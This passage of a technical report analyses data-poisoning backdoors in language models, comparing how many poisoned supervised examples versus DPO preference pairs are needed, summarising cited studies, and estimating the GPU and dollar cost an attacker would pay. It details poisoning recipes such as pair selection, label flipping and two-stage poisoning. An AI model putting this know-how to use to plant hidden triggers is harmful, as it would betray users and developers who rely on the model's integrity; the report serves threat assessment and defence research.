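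Clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The standard job has no room for an equal number of clean examples, because 1,000 poisoned ones would fill it. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of each, at 512 tokens per example, would take 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, twice as much as the standard job.

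*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents, which had been enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, it never appeared. With 2,500, it appeared on at most 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

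At 50,000 documents, with the same type of trigger, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and the amount of clean text differed between the models, so it is hard to tell from them whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text mattered. The later clean training may also explain some of the gap from the gibberish results, since Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining.

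Later training did not remove a backdoor that the model had learned well. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the more effective type of trigger still worked on the largest model 92% of the time after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91% after clean DPO and 93% after reinforcement learning.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of poison that gradually shifts a model's preferences varied with the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

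### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even be necessary for a backdoor to form. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. The examples contained no German. Trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same type, it answered in German on 72% of triggered prompts and never without the trigger.

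Extra training time did not explain the result. The model gave no German answers when it trained on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the full mixture took. When it trained on 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%. In datasets with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, success peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

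Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The trigger always appears together with the same task, so the model can link the hidden behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. Clean examples of that task without the trigger rule out the first link. Their simplified statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, as

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

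Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If q = 1 and the constants take their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and the strength stays at 0.03.

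The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. As n_c grows, the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the experiments, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. That is several times the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for language switching, but their poisoned examples showed the German answers openly.

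The effect also appeared in other tests, including one with a small image classifier. However, the language experiments used only two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and mostly trained adapters. In most of the full fine-tuning runs, the backdoor appeared and then vanished in later epochs, so additional compute made the attack less successful.

A weight publisher has to spend compute on clean data of this kind to plant the backdoor as well as to keep the model useful. If all the examples were equally long, the 100,000 clean ones would take 20 times as much compute as the 5,000 poisoned ones. A data contributor might get the same benefit without supplying any clean examples if the victim's dataset already contained similar ones.

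## Whether preference data plants a backdoor more efficiently than supervised examples

A preference pair takes 8/3 times as much compute as a supervised example of the same length, so DPO plants a backdoor with less compute only if it needs fewer than 3/8 as many examples. Published experiments give little reason to think it does. DPO had the stronger effect in some tests of biased answers, but supervised fine-tuning needed far fewer poisoned examples where the numbers can be compared.

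### The break-even point

Suppose SFT uses n_S examples for E_S epochs and DPO uses n_D pairs for E_D epochs. Full fine-tuning then takes 6·N·L·n_S·E_S FLOP with SFT and 16·N·L·n_D·E_D with DPO, so DPO is cheaper when

$$\frac{n_D\, E_D}{n_S\, E_S} < \frac{6}{16} = \frac{3}{8}$$

If a backdoor takes 80 supervised examples used once, DPO takes less compute only if it can plant the same backdoor with fewer than 30 pairs used once, or fewer than 10 used three times. The threshold depends on the number of epochs, and the table assumes one for each method.

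| Preference training | FLOP per pair | FLOP per SFT example | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 16·N·L | 6·N·L | 0.38 |
| DPO, LoRA | 12·N·L | 4·N·L | 0.33 |
| SimPO or ORPO, full fine-tuning | 12·N·L | 6·N·L | 0.50 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO, full fine-tuning | 22·N·L | 6·N·L | 0.27 |

The rule covers every example in the run, including the clean ones. Suppose a weight publisher needs c clean examples to keep the model useful, whichever method they use, plus k_S poisoned examples for SFT or k_D poisoned pairs for DPO. With one epoch of each, DPO is cheaper only if

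$$k_S > \tfrac{8}{3}\,k_D + \tfrac{5}{3}\,c$$

Even if a single preference pair were enough to plant the backdoor, with 900 clean examples DPO would save compute only if SFT needed more than 1,500 poisoned examples. SFT has needed 20 to 100 poisoned examples for simple backdoors and about 1,000 for a complicated one. To save compute, DPO would therefore also have to need less clean data than SFT.

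An attacker who only contributes data doesn't pay for training, so DPO is better for them whenever it needs fewer poisoned pairs than SFT needs poisoned examples. However, they can't choose which method is used.

### Slanted answers on Llama-2

Das and colleagues came closest to comparing the two methods directly. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to give slanted answers about a political issue, a politician and a company. For each subject, they poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data. The original model's answers scored 0.13 on their negativity scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

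The table averages their results for negative slant over the three subjects. It also gives scores on MMLU, where the untouched model got 0.46.

| Poisoned share | Negativity, SFT | Negativity, DPO | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 33% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

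DPO did better on average and at every share below 100%, where SFT hardly changed the model. But some of that lead came from models that training had damaged. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25, and three of the twelve DPO models scored between 0.19 and 0.23. One of these three had the highest negativity score of any DPO model, 0.61. Leaving out the three models and the matching SFT ones narrows the gap, with DPO averaging 0.24 and SFT 0.20.

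These figures come from the simpler of two data formats. In the other format, each target answer combined the slanted text with an ordinary answer. With that format, the means were 0.21 for SFT and 0.26 for DPO, and DPO's average MMLU score rose to 0.39.

DPO failed to make answers more positive. Its models averaged 0.15 in the simpler format, slightly more negative than the untouched model, while SFT stayed at 0.13. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already so positive about these subjects that the chosen and rejected answers barely differed, leaving DPO little to learn from.

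DPO, which ran for an extra epoch, took four times as much compute as SFT in full fine-tuning if the datasets were equally large, or 4.5 times as much if both methods trained adapters. In full fine-tuning, DPO would have used less compute than SFT only with less than a quarter as many examples. Das and colleagues don't give the number of examples in either dataset, so the true ratio is unknown.

A publisher can choose what share of the data to poison, which further weakens the case for DPO. On fully poisoned data, SFT produced more slant than DPO, did less damage and probably took much less compute. However, the researchers measured negativity only on the chosen subjects. A fully poisoned model might have become more negative about everything, which would not be a backdoor in the strict sense.

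The quality of the answers made more difference than the choice between SFT and DPO. Another supervised attack in the study took its slanted answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. It averaged 0.37 in the simpler format and left the MMLU score at 0.46.

The training settings differed too. SFT used batches of 2 and made 1,000 updates for every 1,000 examples, while DPO used batches of 16 and made about 190. The DPO runs also used a β of 0.01, a tenth of a common value. This tied the model less closely to the reference model, which may have contributed to both the stronger slant and the damage.

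### The same behaviour at two stages

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on poisoned preference data. In one test, the backdoor made a model mention a particular name or topic. The paper measured attack success as the increase in the share of answers with that mention, compared with a model trained on clean data. It also tested poisoning the supervised stage for three of the models.

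| Model | Rise after poisoning SFT data | Rise after poisoning preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86 points | 4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 95 points | 43 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 97 points | 82 points |

Both stages made one pass through HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences with 160,800 training pairs, and trained rank-16 adapters. If the researchers tested the first group of models straight after SFT, those runs took about a third of the compute of the DPO runs and worked better on every model. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the preference data, or about 4,800 pairs, but don't state the share for SFT. The result is therefore better evidence about the compute a publisher would need than about the number of examples a contributor would need.

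*PoisonBench* also shows that a result for one model may not hold for another. With 3% of the preference data poisoned, average success ranged from under 1 point on Yi-1.5-9B to 82 on Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some series and less vulnerable in others. On Llama-3-8B, success was 6 points for one name and 86 for another, and it ranged from 5 to 97 when only the trigger changed.

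The effect also depended on the attack's objective. In a second test, the researchers poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs, to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. On Llama-3-8B, a reward model's score fell by 48 points for helpfulness but only 7 for honesty.

The choice of preference method had a smaller effect. In a version of the second test on Llama-2-7B, DPO lowered the scores by an average of 30 points and SimPO by 28. With adapters, SimPO uses two-thirds as much compute as DPO because it has no reference model. At least in this test, an attacker using preference data could cut compute by a larger proportion than they would reduce the attack's success.

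### Why a learned preference can fail to appear

Like *PoisonBench*, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) finds weak effects. It mostly studies SFT but includes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. After one epoch of training with adapters, the attack success rate was 30% on Pythia-2.8B and 7% on Qwen2.5-7B, even though both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs.

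The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO trains a relative preference. Unlike the SFT loss, the DPO loss can fall without the poisoned answer becoming more likely, and this happened in Cho and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a log-probability of −60 and the ordinary answer with −30. If training lowers the ordinary answer to −70 and leaves the poisoned one unchanged, the poisoned answer becomes the more likely of the two. But the model is no more likely to write it than before, because the probability lost by the ordinary answer has gone to other answers.

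This would matter most for a backdoor that requires specific words. A behaviour such as complying with a request can take many forms, so making refusals less likely may be enough to produce it. That could explain why DPO worked much better in some of the experiments below, though no study has tested the explanation directly.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

The best-known evidence that DPO is easy to poison is from *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF, was enough for DPO, whereas earlier work on PPO had needed at least 4%. The backdoor made models give harmful answers when the trigger was present.

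The low figure depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. The researchers compared random pairs with pairs they selected using a model already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama-2-7B after five epochs:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
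| 0.5% | 212 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed about 4% of the data to be poisoned to reach the rating that selected pairs reached at 0.5%. PPO needed a similar share, so DPO's advantage over PPO came from selecting the pairs. The earlier PPO study had also tried selecting data by differences in reward, but this did not help.

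Selecting which pairs to poison adds compute. It saves none in training, because the poisoned pairs replace clean ones and the dataset stays the same size. Training a model on the clean pairs for one epoch with adapters takes 12·N·L FLOP per pair, and scoring each pair under the trained and reference models takes another 8·N·L. The five-epoch attack takes 60·N·L per pair, so selection adds a third to that. If the clean model also trains for five epochs, selection more than doubles the total.

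A data contributor would have to run that extra training, although the attack otherwise requires none. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the most effective pairs differ from model to model, so the contributor would need to know which model the victim plans to train.

Even 212 pairs is more than the 50 to 90 supervised examples that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo, and the model was trained on the pairs for up to five epochs. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the models and the measures of success differ. But DPO would have needed to succeed with fewer than 34 pairs in a single epoch to use less compute than 90 supervised examples, and in this experiment 43 selected pairs had no more effect than random ones after five epochs.

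### When "cost" means flipped labels

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses "cost" to mean the number of preference labels an attacker reverses. The attacker is an annotator who can change which of two answers is marked as preferred but can't alter the prompt or the answers.

Their central result is that different sets of flipped labels can train the same reward model. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, the numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and answer. Each pair affects training through the difference between the features of its two answers. The sum of these differences determines the final reward, and each pair's label determines how its difference counts in that sum.

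In a reward model with a single feature, reversing the label on a pair with a feature difference of 2 changes the sum of signed differences by as much as reversing the labels on two pairs with a difference of 1, so one flip can replace two. A real model has thousands of features, and the sums for all of them have to match at once. Fewer flips can therefore be enough only when pairs greatly outnumber features. In simulations, the savings began at about five pairs per feature.

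Kusaka and colleagues tested this on models with 3,072 to 5,120 features, starting from an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Their method cut the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20–30% on the full HH-RLHF dataset, but did not reduce it on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. The standard job, with 1,000 pairs, would be too small to benefit.

The reduced attack was sometimes weaker. On HH-RLHF, the original attack made answers from Phi-3.5-mini 55% longer, and the version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer. The behaviour also had no trigger, so the experiments don't measure how many flips a backdoor needs.

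Flipping fewer pairs does not change the training compute, since a pair takes the same arithmetic whichever answer is preferred. To reduce the number of changes to someone else's data, the attacker also has to obtain the features for every pair. This takes a forward pass on both answers, or 4·N·L FLOP per pair, which is a quarter of what one epoch of full DPO training takes.

### Poisoning two stages of the same model

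Developers often run SFT and then DPO, and the two datasets may come from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on both datasets. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

The SFT dataset had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90% immediately after SFT. This agrees well with the counts from Souly and colleagues. One epoch of DPO on clean preference data then brought the rate close to zero.

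Sanderson and colleagues report the amount of poisoned SFT data as a percentage of the 4,500 refusals, but the amount of poisoned DPO data as a percentage of the whole preference set. Equal percentages therefore represent very different numbers of examples. The table converts their results for Qwen3-1.7B into approximate counts, assuming they used the same 42,537 pairs as Pathmanathan and colleagues.

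| Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Total | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 | 0 | Up to 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 640 | 640 | 93% |
| 0 | 850 | 850 | 100% |
| 22 | 425 | 450 | 100% |
| 90 | 210 | 300 | 61% |

Poisoning both stages took about 450 examples in total to achieve what took up to 850 when only the preference data was poisoned. But the paper's comparison between splits is misleading because it adds percentages of two datasets of different sizes. It describes the last row as a larger budget than the one above it, because 2% plus 0.5% is more than 0.5% plus 1%, although the last row uses about a third fewer examples.

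The researchers call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that an attack on one stage can look negligible and still contribute to a successful attack on both. This description fits the SFT attacker, whose backdoor seems to vanish after clean DPO, better than it fits the DPO attacker, since poisoned preference data succeeded alone when there was enough of it.

The finding is stronger for PPO. Poisoning up to 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on its own, and poisoning only the SFT data had almost none either. Poisoning both worked on the larger models, but not on Qwen3-1.7B.

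These combined attacks used the same trigger at both stages. When two independent attackers used different triggers, their attacks did not reinforce each other. With both triggers present, Llama-3-8B behaved much as it did with the DPO trigger alone.

The same experiments roughly test the break-even rule, under which DPO takes less compute only if it needs fewer than 3/8 as many poisoned examples as SFT. SFT passed 90% success with 90 poisoned examples, while DPO alone reached 93% with about 640 poisoned pairs, roughly seven times as many. If the sequences were equally long, the poisoned part of the DPO data took about 19 times as much compute.

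That comparison probably understates what DPO can do. The poisoned SFT examples contained harmful answers chosen for the purpose, while the poisoned pairs only swapped the preference between two existing answers, which often differ little. A publisher could write pairs with a sharper contrast, but would still have to cut the number of pairs by a factor of about 19 to break even with SFT on the poisoned data.

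For a data contributor, the order of training can matter more than efficiency. Ninety supervised examples are useless if the victim later runs clean DPO that removes the backdoor, so 640 preference pairs may be the better attack. But Hu and colleagues found that a well-learned backdoor from pretraining survived clean DPO. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data trained models to be harmless, which directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and this may explain the difference.

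### A fair test at equal compute

Averaging these studies would not give a meaningful estimate of how many supervised examples one preference pair is worth, because each study measured a different outcome. Das and colleagues graded negativity, Pathmanathan and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of harm, Fu and colleagues counted mentions, and Sanderson and colleagues checked whether models complied. No common scale converts a rating of 3.4 out of 5 into a percentage of successful attacks.

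The training also differed. Runs lasted one to five epochs, some studies trained adapters while others trained every weight, and β varied tenfold. Most of the preference studies report the poisoned share of a single dataset. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, as Souly and colleagues found for supervised examples, those percentages would not apply to a dataset of another size.

A fair test would start both methods from the same model and use the same backdoor, trigger and prompts. The chosen answer in each preference pair would be the target answer in the matching SFT example, so that neither method had better data. The clean data would match in the same way. Both methods would train the same set of weights, with the same number of hyperparameter trials.

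The total FLOP would then be equal. One epoch of full DPO on 1,000 pairs takes 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, enough for one epoch of SFT on about 2,670 examples of the same length, or 2.67 epochs on 1,000 examples. A thorough test would include both versions of SFT, because the model may learn more from new examples than from repeated ones. If a model had to generate the rejected answers, that compute would count towards DPO's total.

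The experimenters would vary the number of poisoned examples at two or more dataset sizes and repeat each run several times. They would measure the model's general ability and how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger. The test should also cover at least one behaviour that requires exact wording and one that can take many forms, since DPO's relative loss may affect the two differently.

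## What an attacker would spend: from FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

At late-2026 rental prices, the arithmetic in the standard job costs about 7 cents with supervised fine-tuning and 20 cents with DPO. For a much larger job, three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model, it costs about $39 with supervised fine-tuning and $105 with DPO. Starting the machines, testing the model, generating data and paying people can each cost more than a small training run.

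The conversion from arithmetic to money is

$$\text{dollars} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{effective throughput} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{hourly price}$$

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The number of GPU-hours a job needs is its total FLOP divided by 3,600 times the effective throughput, which is the number of FLOP per second that a GPU achieves in a real run. The calculations here assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, at $4.39 an hour. At that throughput, the standard job takes 61 seconds with SFT (2.46 × 10¹⁶ FLOP) and 164 seconds with DPO (6.55 × 10¹⁶ FLOP).

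### Why GPUs fall short of their advertised speed

Nvidia advertises a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 40% of the peak. Nvidia also quotes a figure twice as high, but it applies only to matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use.

A GPU can reach its peak speed only if data arrive as fast as it can process them. The H100's memory supplies about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two FLOP per token in the forward pass, so each byte read supports one FLOP per token in the batch. To reach the H100's peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, a batch therefore needs about 989/3.35, or roughly 300, tokens. One 512-token example is enough, but a single 100-token example would limit the chip to about a third of its peak.

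The optimiser also slows down training with small batches. It performs few FLOP, but at every update it moves about 28 bytes per parameter to or from memory, or 224 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. This takes at least 47 milliseconds on an H200, which has faster memory than the H100 and enough to fully fine-tune a model of this size. The arithmetic for one standard example takes 61 milliseconds, so updating after every example would increase the running time by about three-quarters. With eight examples per update, the increase is about 10%.

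Other delays come from steps that do little arithmetic per byte, such as normalisation, and from GPUs waiting for one another's results when they share a model.

Published running times suggest that small jobs often run at well below 40% of a GPU's peak throughput. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, each combination of task, model and attack took about two hours on A100 GPUs. One set of runs trained adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model with two passes through 20,000 examples of at most 1,024 tokens, which requires at most 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If each run used one GPU, it averaged at most 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 23% of the A100's peak of 312 × 10¹². The average was probably much lower, because most multiple-choice questions are far shorter than 1,024 tokens. However, the two hours may include testing, in which case the rate during training was higher than the two-hour average.

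Start-up time makes the shortfall worse, because the GPU is idle while the software loads and the model's weights arrive from storage. The timings by Yao and colleagues imply a fixed delay of roughly 0.27 hours per run. On the H100, that delay would cost $1.19, about 16 times the cost of the arithmetic in the standard SFT job.

### Prices in late 2026

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the hourly rates below in late November 2026. The last two columns assume that each GPU achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit throughput.

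| GPU | Memory | Price per hour | Effective throughput (10¹⁴ FLOP per second) | Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer card) | 24 GB | $0.89 | 0.66 | $3.75 |
| A100 SXM | 80 GB | $2.19 | 1.25 | $4.87 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | $4.39 | 4.0 | $3.05 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $5.29 | 4.0 | $3.67 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 | 9.0 | $2.47 |

The GPU with the highest hourly price has the lowest price per FLOP, but prices per FLOP vary only by a factor of two. Runpod bills by the second, so a one-minute job doesn't incur a full hour's charge. Its Community Cloud is cheaper, with the H100 SXM from $2.69 an hour and the H200 from $3.59.

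H100 rental prices vary widely between companies. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour, with most single-GPU offers between $2 and $7. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs without a long contract had sold out. An attacker may therefore be unable to rent a GPU even at the listed price.

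Fine-tuning services charge by the token instead. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, trains adapters. It charged $0.40 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, with a rise to $0.44 due on 17 July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Together AI charged $0.48 per million tokens in July 2026 for supervised adapter training on models of up to 16 billion parameters (Morph, 2026, *Together AI Pricing*). The standard job's 512,000 tokens would cost 23 cents on Tinker at the higher price and 25 cents on Together AI.

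The arithmetic for the same adapter training costs about 5 cents on a rented H100, so the services charge roughly five times as much. Huynh puts Tinker's premium for small models at 2–4 times the raw GPU cost, which at Runpod's price would correspond to an effective throughput of 1.8–3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. But customers of a service don't pay for start-up time, so a single small job may well cost less on the service than on a rented GPU.

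Service prices for mixture-of-experts models depend on more than the amount of arithmetic. A copy of Tinker's January 2026 price list on SkillsMP gives $0.36 per million training tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. That is 10% less than the price for Qwen3-8B, although each token takes about 60% less arithmetic. The provider still has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory.

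### The budget for one run

The table gives the cost of training for one epoch on 512-token examples, using the H100's price and a throughput of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Each DPO example is a pair of 512-token sequences. The largest model is Kimi-K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026, *Pick Your Poison*).

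| Model | Training | GPU-minutes, 1,000 examples | Cost | GPU-hours, 10,000 examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | SFT, full | 1.0 | $0.07 | 0.17 | $0.75 |
| 8 billion | SFT, LoRA | 0.7 | $0.05 | 0.11 | $0.50 |
| 8 billion | DPO, full | 2.7 | $0.20 | 0.46 | $2.00 |
| 8 billion | DPO, LoRA | 2.0 | $0.15 | 0.34 | $1.50 |
| 70 billion | SFT, full | 9.0 | $0.66 | 1.5 | $6.56 |
| 70 billion | SFT, LoRA | 6.0 | $0.44 | 1.0 | $4.37 |
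| 70 billion | DPO, full | 24 | $1.75 | 4.0 | $17.48 |
| 70 billion | DPO, LoRA | 18 | $1.31 | 3.0 | $13.11 |
| 1 trillion (32 billion active) | SFT, full | 4.1 | $0.30 | 0.68 | $3.00 |
| 1 trillion (32 billion active) | SFT, LoRA | 2.7 | $0.20 | 0.46 | $2.00 |
| 1 trillion (32 billion active) | DPO, full | 11 | $0.80 | 1.8 | $7.99 |
| 1 trillion (32 billion active) | DPO, LoRA | 8.2 | $0.60 | 1.4 | $5.99 |

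Some rows underestimate the cost. Ko's timings suggest that adapters lengthen a run by about 20%. Mixture-of-experts models tend to use GPUs less efficiently than dense ones. Reflection AI reached only 21% of peak speed in pretraining, and at that rate the costs in the last four rows would roughly double.

The larger 70-billion-parameter job makes three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each. Full SFT takes 1.29 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 9.0 GPU-hours, and DPO takes 3.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 24 GPU-hours. These are the runs priced at $39 and $105 at the start of this section.

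### The minimum number of GPUs

The table assumes that every job runs on one GPU, but only the smaller ones fit. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Runpod charges $4.79 per H100-hour for clusters, so 16 H100s cost about $77 an hour. Split across 16 GPUs, the 1,000-example SFT run takes 34 seconds and costs 72 cents. If starting the cluster and loading the model takes 15 minutes, that adds $19.

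The gap is wider for the trillion-parameter model. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning needs 16 terabytes of memory, the combined memory of 200 H100s. The largest cluster that Runpod rents without a reservation has 64 GPUs. A cluster of that size would have enough memory only with B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, and would cost $691 an hour. LoRA reduces the requirement to about 2 terabytes, which takes at least 25 H100s, or 32 if they come in machines of eight. Renting 32 H100s costs $153 an hour, so 15 minutes of start-up would cost $38, while the arithmetic for 1,000 supervised examples costs about 20 cents.

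Some providers rent only whole machines. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists a machine with eight H100s at Amazon for $47.76 an hour. Someone who had to rent two of these machines for a full hour would pay about $96 for a job whose computation alone would cost less than a dollar.

A fine-tuning service avoids this problem because many customers share the hardware. Thinking Machines announced that anyone could use its Tinker service to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. A customer who could not afford to rent a cluster can therefore fine-tune such a model, although the provider runs the training.

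### What researchers have reported

Several papers give GPU-hours for attacks of this kind. The table converts them into dollars at Runpod's standard November 2026 prices.

| Work | GPU-hours | GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier harmful fine-tuning attacks | 0.38–1.08 | A100, A800 or H100 | $0.83–2.94 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues | 1.00–1.83 | H200 | $5.29–9.68 |
| One backdoor run, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | About 2 | A100 | $4.38 |
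| Search over many runs, Muhamed and colleagues | About 76 | H200 | $402 |
| Instruction tuning, Tulu 3-8B | 500 | H100 | $2,195 |
| Instruction tuning, InfinityInstruct-7B | 1,024 | H100 | $4,495 |
| Instruction tuning, Orca-13B | 2,560 | A100 | $5,606 |

The first two rows and the last three come from *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They compared the cost of making a finished model comply with harmful requests against the cost of training a pretrained model to follow instructions without any safety training. For their own attacks, they fully fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised runs of 500 steps took 1.00 to 1.83 hours, and reinforcement learning runs of 100 steps took 1.33 to 1.83 hours.

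Most of these attacks had no trigger, so they weren't backdoors. Their training times are still relevant, since a training step requires the same computation whatever behaviour is being trained. Feng and colleagues also trained one backdoor with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which probably took about as long as their other 100-step runs.

They conclude that instruction tuning is about 270 to 1,400 times as expensive as their attacks, but that range compares hours on different GPUs and uses only their slowest attack, which took 1.83 hours. In dollars, the range for that attack is about 230 to 580 times, because an A100-hour costs much less than an H200-hour. For their fastest attack, the dollar range is 415 to 1,060 times. By any of these measures, an attacker saves a great deal by starting from a finished model.

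The two A100-hours in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) cover one combination of task, model and attack. The paper's main results cover 30 combinations, which would take about 60 GPU-hours and cost $131 if each used a single GPU. The researchers ran each combination only once so that they could cover more of them.

Muhamed and colleagues (September 2026) studied attackers who train many models to find out which set of poisoned examples works best. A short run, including testing the resulting model, took about 3 minutes on one H200, and a longer run took about 40. At Runpod's price, the short run costs $0.26 and the longer one $3.53. The longer runs used about 900 clean examples but made 100 passes through them, which is as much training as a single pass through 90,000.

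One search with short runs took about 76 GPU-hours, consistent with the budget of 1,500 runs. The reported cloud cost of such searches is $75 to $150, which over 76 hours works out to $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, well below the late-2026 price of renting an H200. The search would cost about $400 at Runpod's standard H200 rate and $270 on its Community Cloud. If all 1,500 runs had taken 40 minutes each, the search would have needed 1,000 GPU-hours, or about $5,300 at the standard rate.

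### Costs outside the final run

A budget for one successful run omits the cost of failed runs. Success varied widely between Pallakonda and colleagues' runs on the same data, so an attacker who wants a complicated behaviour may have to train several models and keep the best. Choosing a learning rate also takes trial runs. Twenty runs of the standard SFT job would cost $1.50 for the computation alone, but about $25 if each had the start-up delay implied by Yao and colleagues' timings. Running them one after another on the same machine would avoid much of that delay.

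The attacker also needs to test each trial with and without the trigger. At the speed Yao and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, generating 2,000 test answers takes 0.24 A100-hours and costs 52 cents, about seven times the cost of the arithmetic for training. Grading the answers may require another model.

Data can cost more than training. Public datasets are free, but an attacker who wants new clean examples may pay to have a commercial model write them. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of its mid-priced models. Writing 1,000 answers of 256 tokens to prompts of the same length would cost $3.58, nearly 50 times the cost of the arithmetic for one SFT run on them. Generating a second answer to each prompt for DPO would double the total to about $7.17, and the added $3.58 is far more than it would cost to train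 on the second answers.

Someone who publishes model weights can distribute them through a model-sharing site, but the customer of a fine-tuning service may have to pay for hosting. Together AI bills hosting separately, by the minute. Toolradar, a software comparison site, lists a dedicated H100 on Together AI at $5.49 an hour, or $132 a day. One day of hosting would cost over 500 times as much as training on the standard job's tokens.

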